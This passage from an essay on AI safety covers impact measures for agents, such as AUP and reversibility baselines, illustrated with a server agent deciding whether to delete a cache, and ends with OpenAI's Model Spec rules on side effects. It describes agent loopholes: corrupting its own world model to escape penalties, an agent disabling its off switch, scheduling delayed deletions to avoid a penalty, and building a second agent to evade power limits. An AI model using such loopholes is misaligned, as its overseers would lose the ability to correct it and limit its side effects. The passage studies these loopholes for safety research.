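An agent with an impact measure can work without a similar past case, but it must predict what it could still do after each action. In the gridworld experiments, the researchers supplied much of that prediction. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the version of AUP that passed all five tests used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead.

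The agents learned the rest from experience. Turner and colleagues' gridworld agent explored at random for 4,000 rounds to learn the values of its auxiliary goals, so it almost certainly wedged the box in the corner many times before it learned not to. Their SafeLife paper acknowledges that an agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

Nobody has a perfect model of the company's server. If the agent estimates its Q-values from the forty earlier deletions, none of which affected billing, it may predict that deleting rates-cache will leave the value for invoices at 8. The penalty for deletion then drops from 11 to 3 and its score rises to 0.7, above the 0.6 for moving the directory. Raising λ can't correct this mistake, because deletion scores higher than moving at every positive λ, and once λ passes about 3.3, the agent does nothing.

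With deduplication, the agent has no relevant experience, but a neural network still produces an estimate. The estimate depends on how the network generalizes from the actions it has seen, so it may rate a dangerous new action as harmless. The agent therefore still depends on similar cases, but their influence is in the network's weights, where it is harder to inspect than a retrieved record.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that an agent uses its own imperfect world model to compute both the baseline and the deviation from it. They found little research on how an impact measure behaves as that model changes, and they consider the question as important as the choice of baseline. The agent also has an incentive to corrupt its model. If it comes to believe that deletions change very little, it keeps the reward and avoids the penalty.

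A program can also learn to judge reversibility without estimating values for a set of goals. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites work by Grinsztajn and colleagues, who trained a program to do this from the order in which observations occur. For example, if broken vases often follow intact ones but intact vases never follow broken ones, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. This method also requires experience of similar cases.

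### Why lost options may be easier to predict

Predicting a loss of options takes less knowledge than predicting a specific harm. The agent can foresee the billing outage only if it knows which program reads rates-cache and what that program does without it. But knowing that it is about to destroy 60 gigabytes of data it cannot recreate is enough to foresee a loss of options. A model with a good general understanding of files could work that out even for a directory unlike any it had handled before.

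This is fairly convincing for deletions. It is less convincing for deduplication, which destroys nothing, because the agent would have to know how much memory the feature uses to see which other goals the feature might obstruct.

Much of what an agent rightly deletes, such as old logs, is also impossible to recreate. A measure that treats every lost state alike doesn't distinguish the logs from the tax tables. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people most want to keep reachable, perhaps using human feedback. That would help, but people would first have to recognize which states matter.

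Naiff and Goel add that an impact measure doesn't need to be accurate about very destructive actions, as long as it rates them as destructive enough to avoid. Where the impact is uncertain, the measure can err towards caution, though the agent will then do somewhat less useful work. They also expect people to agree more about what is impactful than about what is good. They say Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful. If people disagree about how impactful an action is, the agent can use the highest estimate.

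A designer can also penalize unfamiliar actions by default. Krakovna and colleagues' program does something like this, because it treats every state as unreachable from every other until the agent has found a route. Suppose the agent could reach 90 percent of all states from the baseline, but an action takes it to a state it has never visited. It knows no way out of the new state, so the penalty starts at about 0.9 (ignoring the number of steps) and falls only as the agent finds routes back.

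This default works because the program stores its routes in a table, where a missing entry is obvious. A neural network has no missing entries, so the designer would need a separate detector of unfamiliar situations, as Plaut and colleagues' algorithm does. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent learned of the penalty only by taking the action. Applying the default to predicted states could prevent that, but the agent would then also avoid harmless new actions, as Ebtekar and Cohen's agent does. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) proposes that the agent ask the designer when the penalty is high, which would let it try new things with permission.

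### Problems that remain with perfect forecasts

Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that stops acting on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that an agent compared against such a baseline could cause smaller harms without penalty. If doing nothing on a winding road leads to a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Likewise, if the server's disk is minutes from filling up and stopping every program, deleting the tax tables may look no worse than doing nothing.

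The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects entirely. Suppose the agent schedules a job that will delete rates-cache at midnight. Right afterwards it could still cancel the job, so its ability to achieve other goals has barely changed and the penalty is small. At midnight, the deletion happens whether or not the agent does anything, so it receives no penalty. For a similar reason, an agent using the version of AUP without a model to look ahead disabled its off switch.

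The usual remedy is to simulate a period of inaction after the action and compare it with inaction from the start. The job then deletes the tables in only one of the simulations. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent simulated this way can jump but can't prepare to land. An agent that stops a service to update it would likewise receive the penalty for a permanent shutdown, because it never restarts the service in the simulation.

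Offsetting is sometimes desirable too. Lindner and colleagues describe an example from later work by Krakovna and others, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping and the wind could knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and simulated inaction, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Similarly, a server agent that opens a firewall port to copy files would have no incentive to close it afterwards. Lindner and colleagues conclude that existing baselines either remove the incentive for useful offsetting or also encourage harmful offsetting.

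A large change isn't necessarily a bad one. Naiff and Goel imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a greater mass of oxygen. They also take an extreme case from Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI's actions nudge the Earth slightly and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of matter in comparison.

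The weight on the penalty is also hard to set. In SafeLife, a high enough weight made the agent stop moving. Designers can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may take the agent from inaction to unsafe behavior.

AUP measures what the agent itself can achieve. Naiff and Goel describe a loophole, from Armstrong, in which an agent that must not increase its own power builds a second agent to act for it. A penalty for losing abilities is harder to evade by building a second agent.

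### Written rules for deployed agents

Companies that sell language-model agents also describe in writing how they want the agents to handle side effects, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, an agent should fill in the details of a vague instruction while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) recommends asking clarifying questions when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants. It also presents controlling side effects as a way to limit the damage when a model understands its task but makes a mistake.

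OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly address as one aim. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences. This principle covers deleting rates-cache if the agent has seen the billing service's settings. It gives little guidance about deduplication to an agent that can't foresee what the feature will do.

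*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level, which only OpenAI can set, to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it makes no practical difference according to Anthropic's model Opus. He also quotes a root-level rule that a model should treat its side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent following this rule couldn't delete the tax tables because it thought the server was probably a copy.

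Under another addition, a model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This would rule out Armstrong's second agent if models obeyed it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue, according to Mowshowitz, whereas the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action. An agent with a rule such as "ask before deleting the only copy of a file" knows exactly when to stop, but the rule covers only dangers that somebody thought of. An agent with a careful character could also hesitate over deduplication, because the feature is obviously new to it, but probably wouldn't hesitate over rates-cache.
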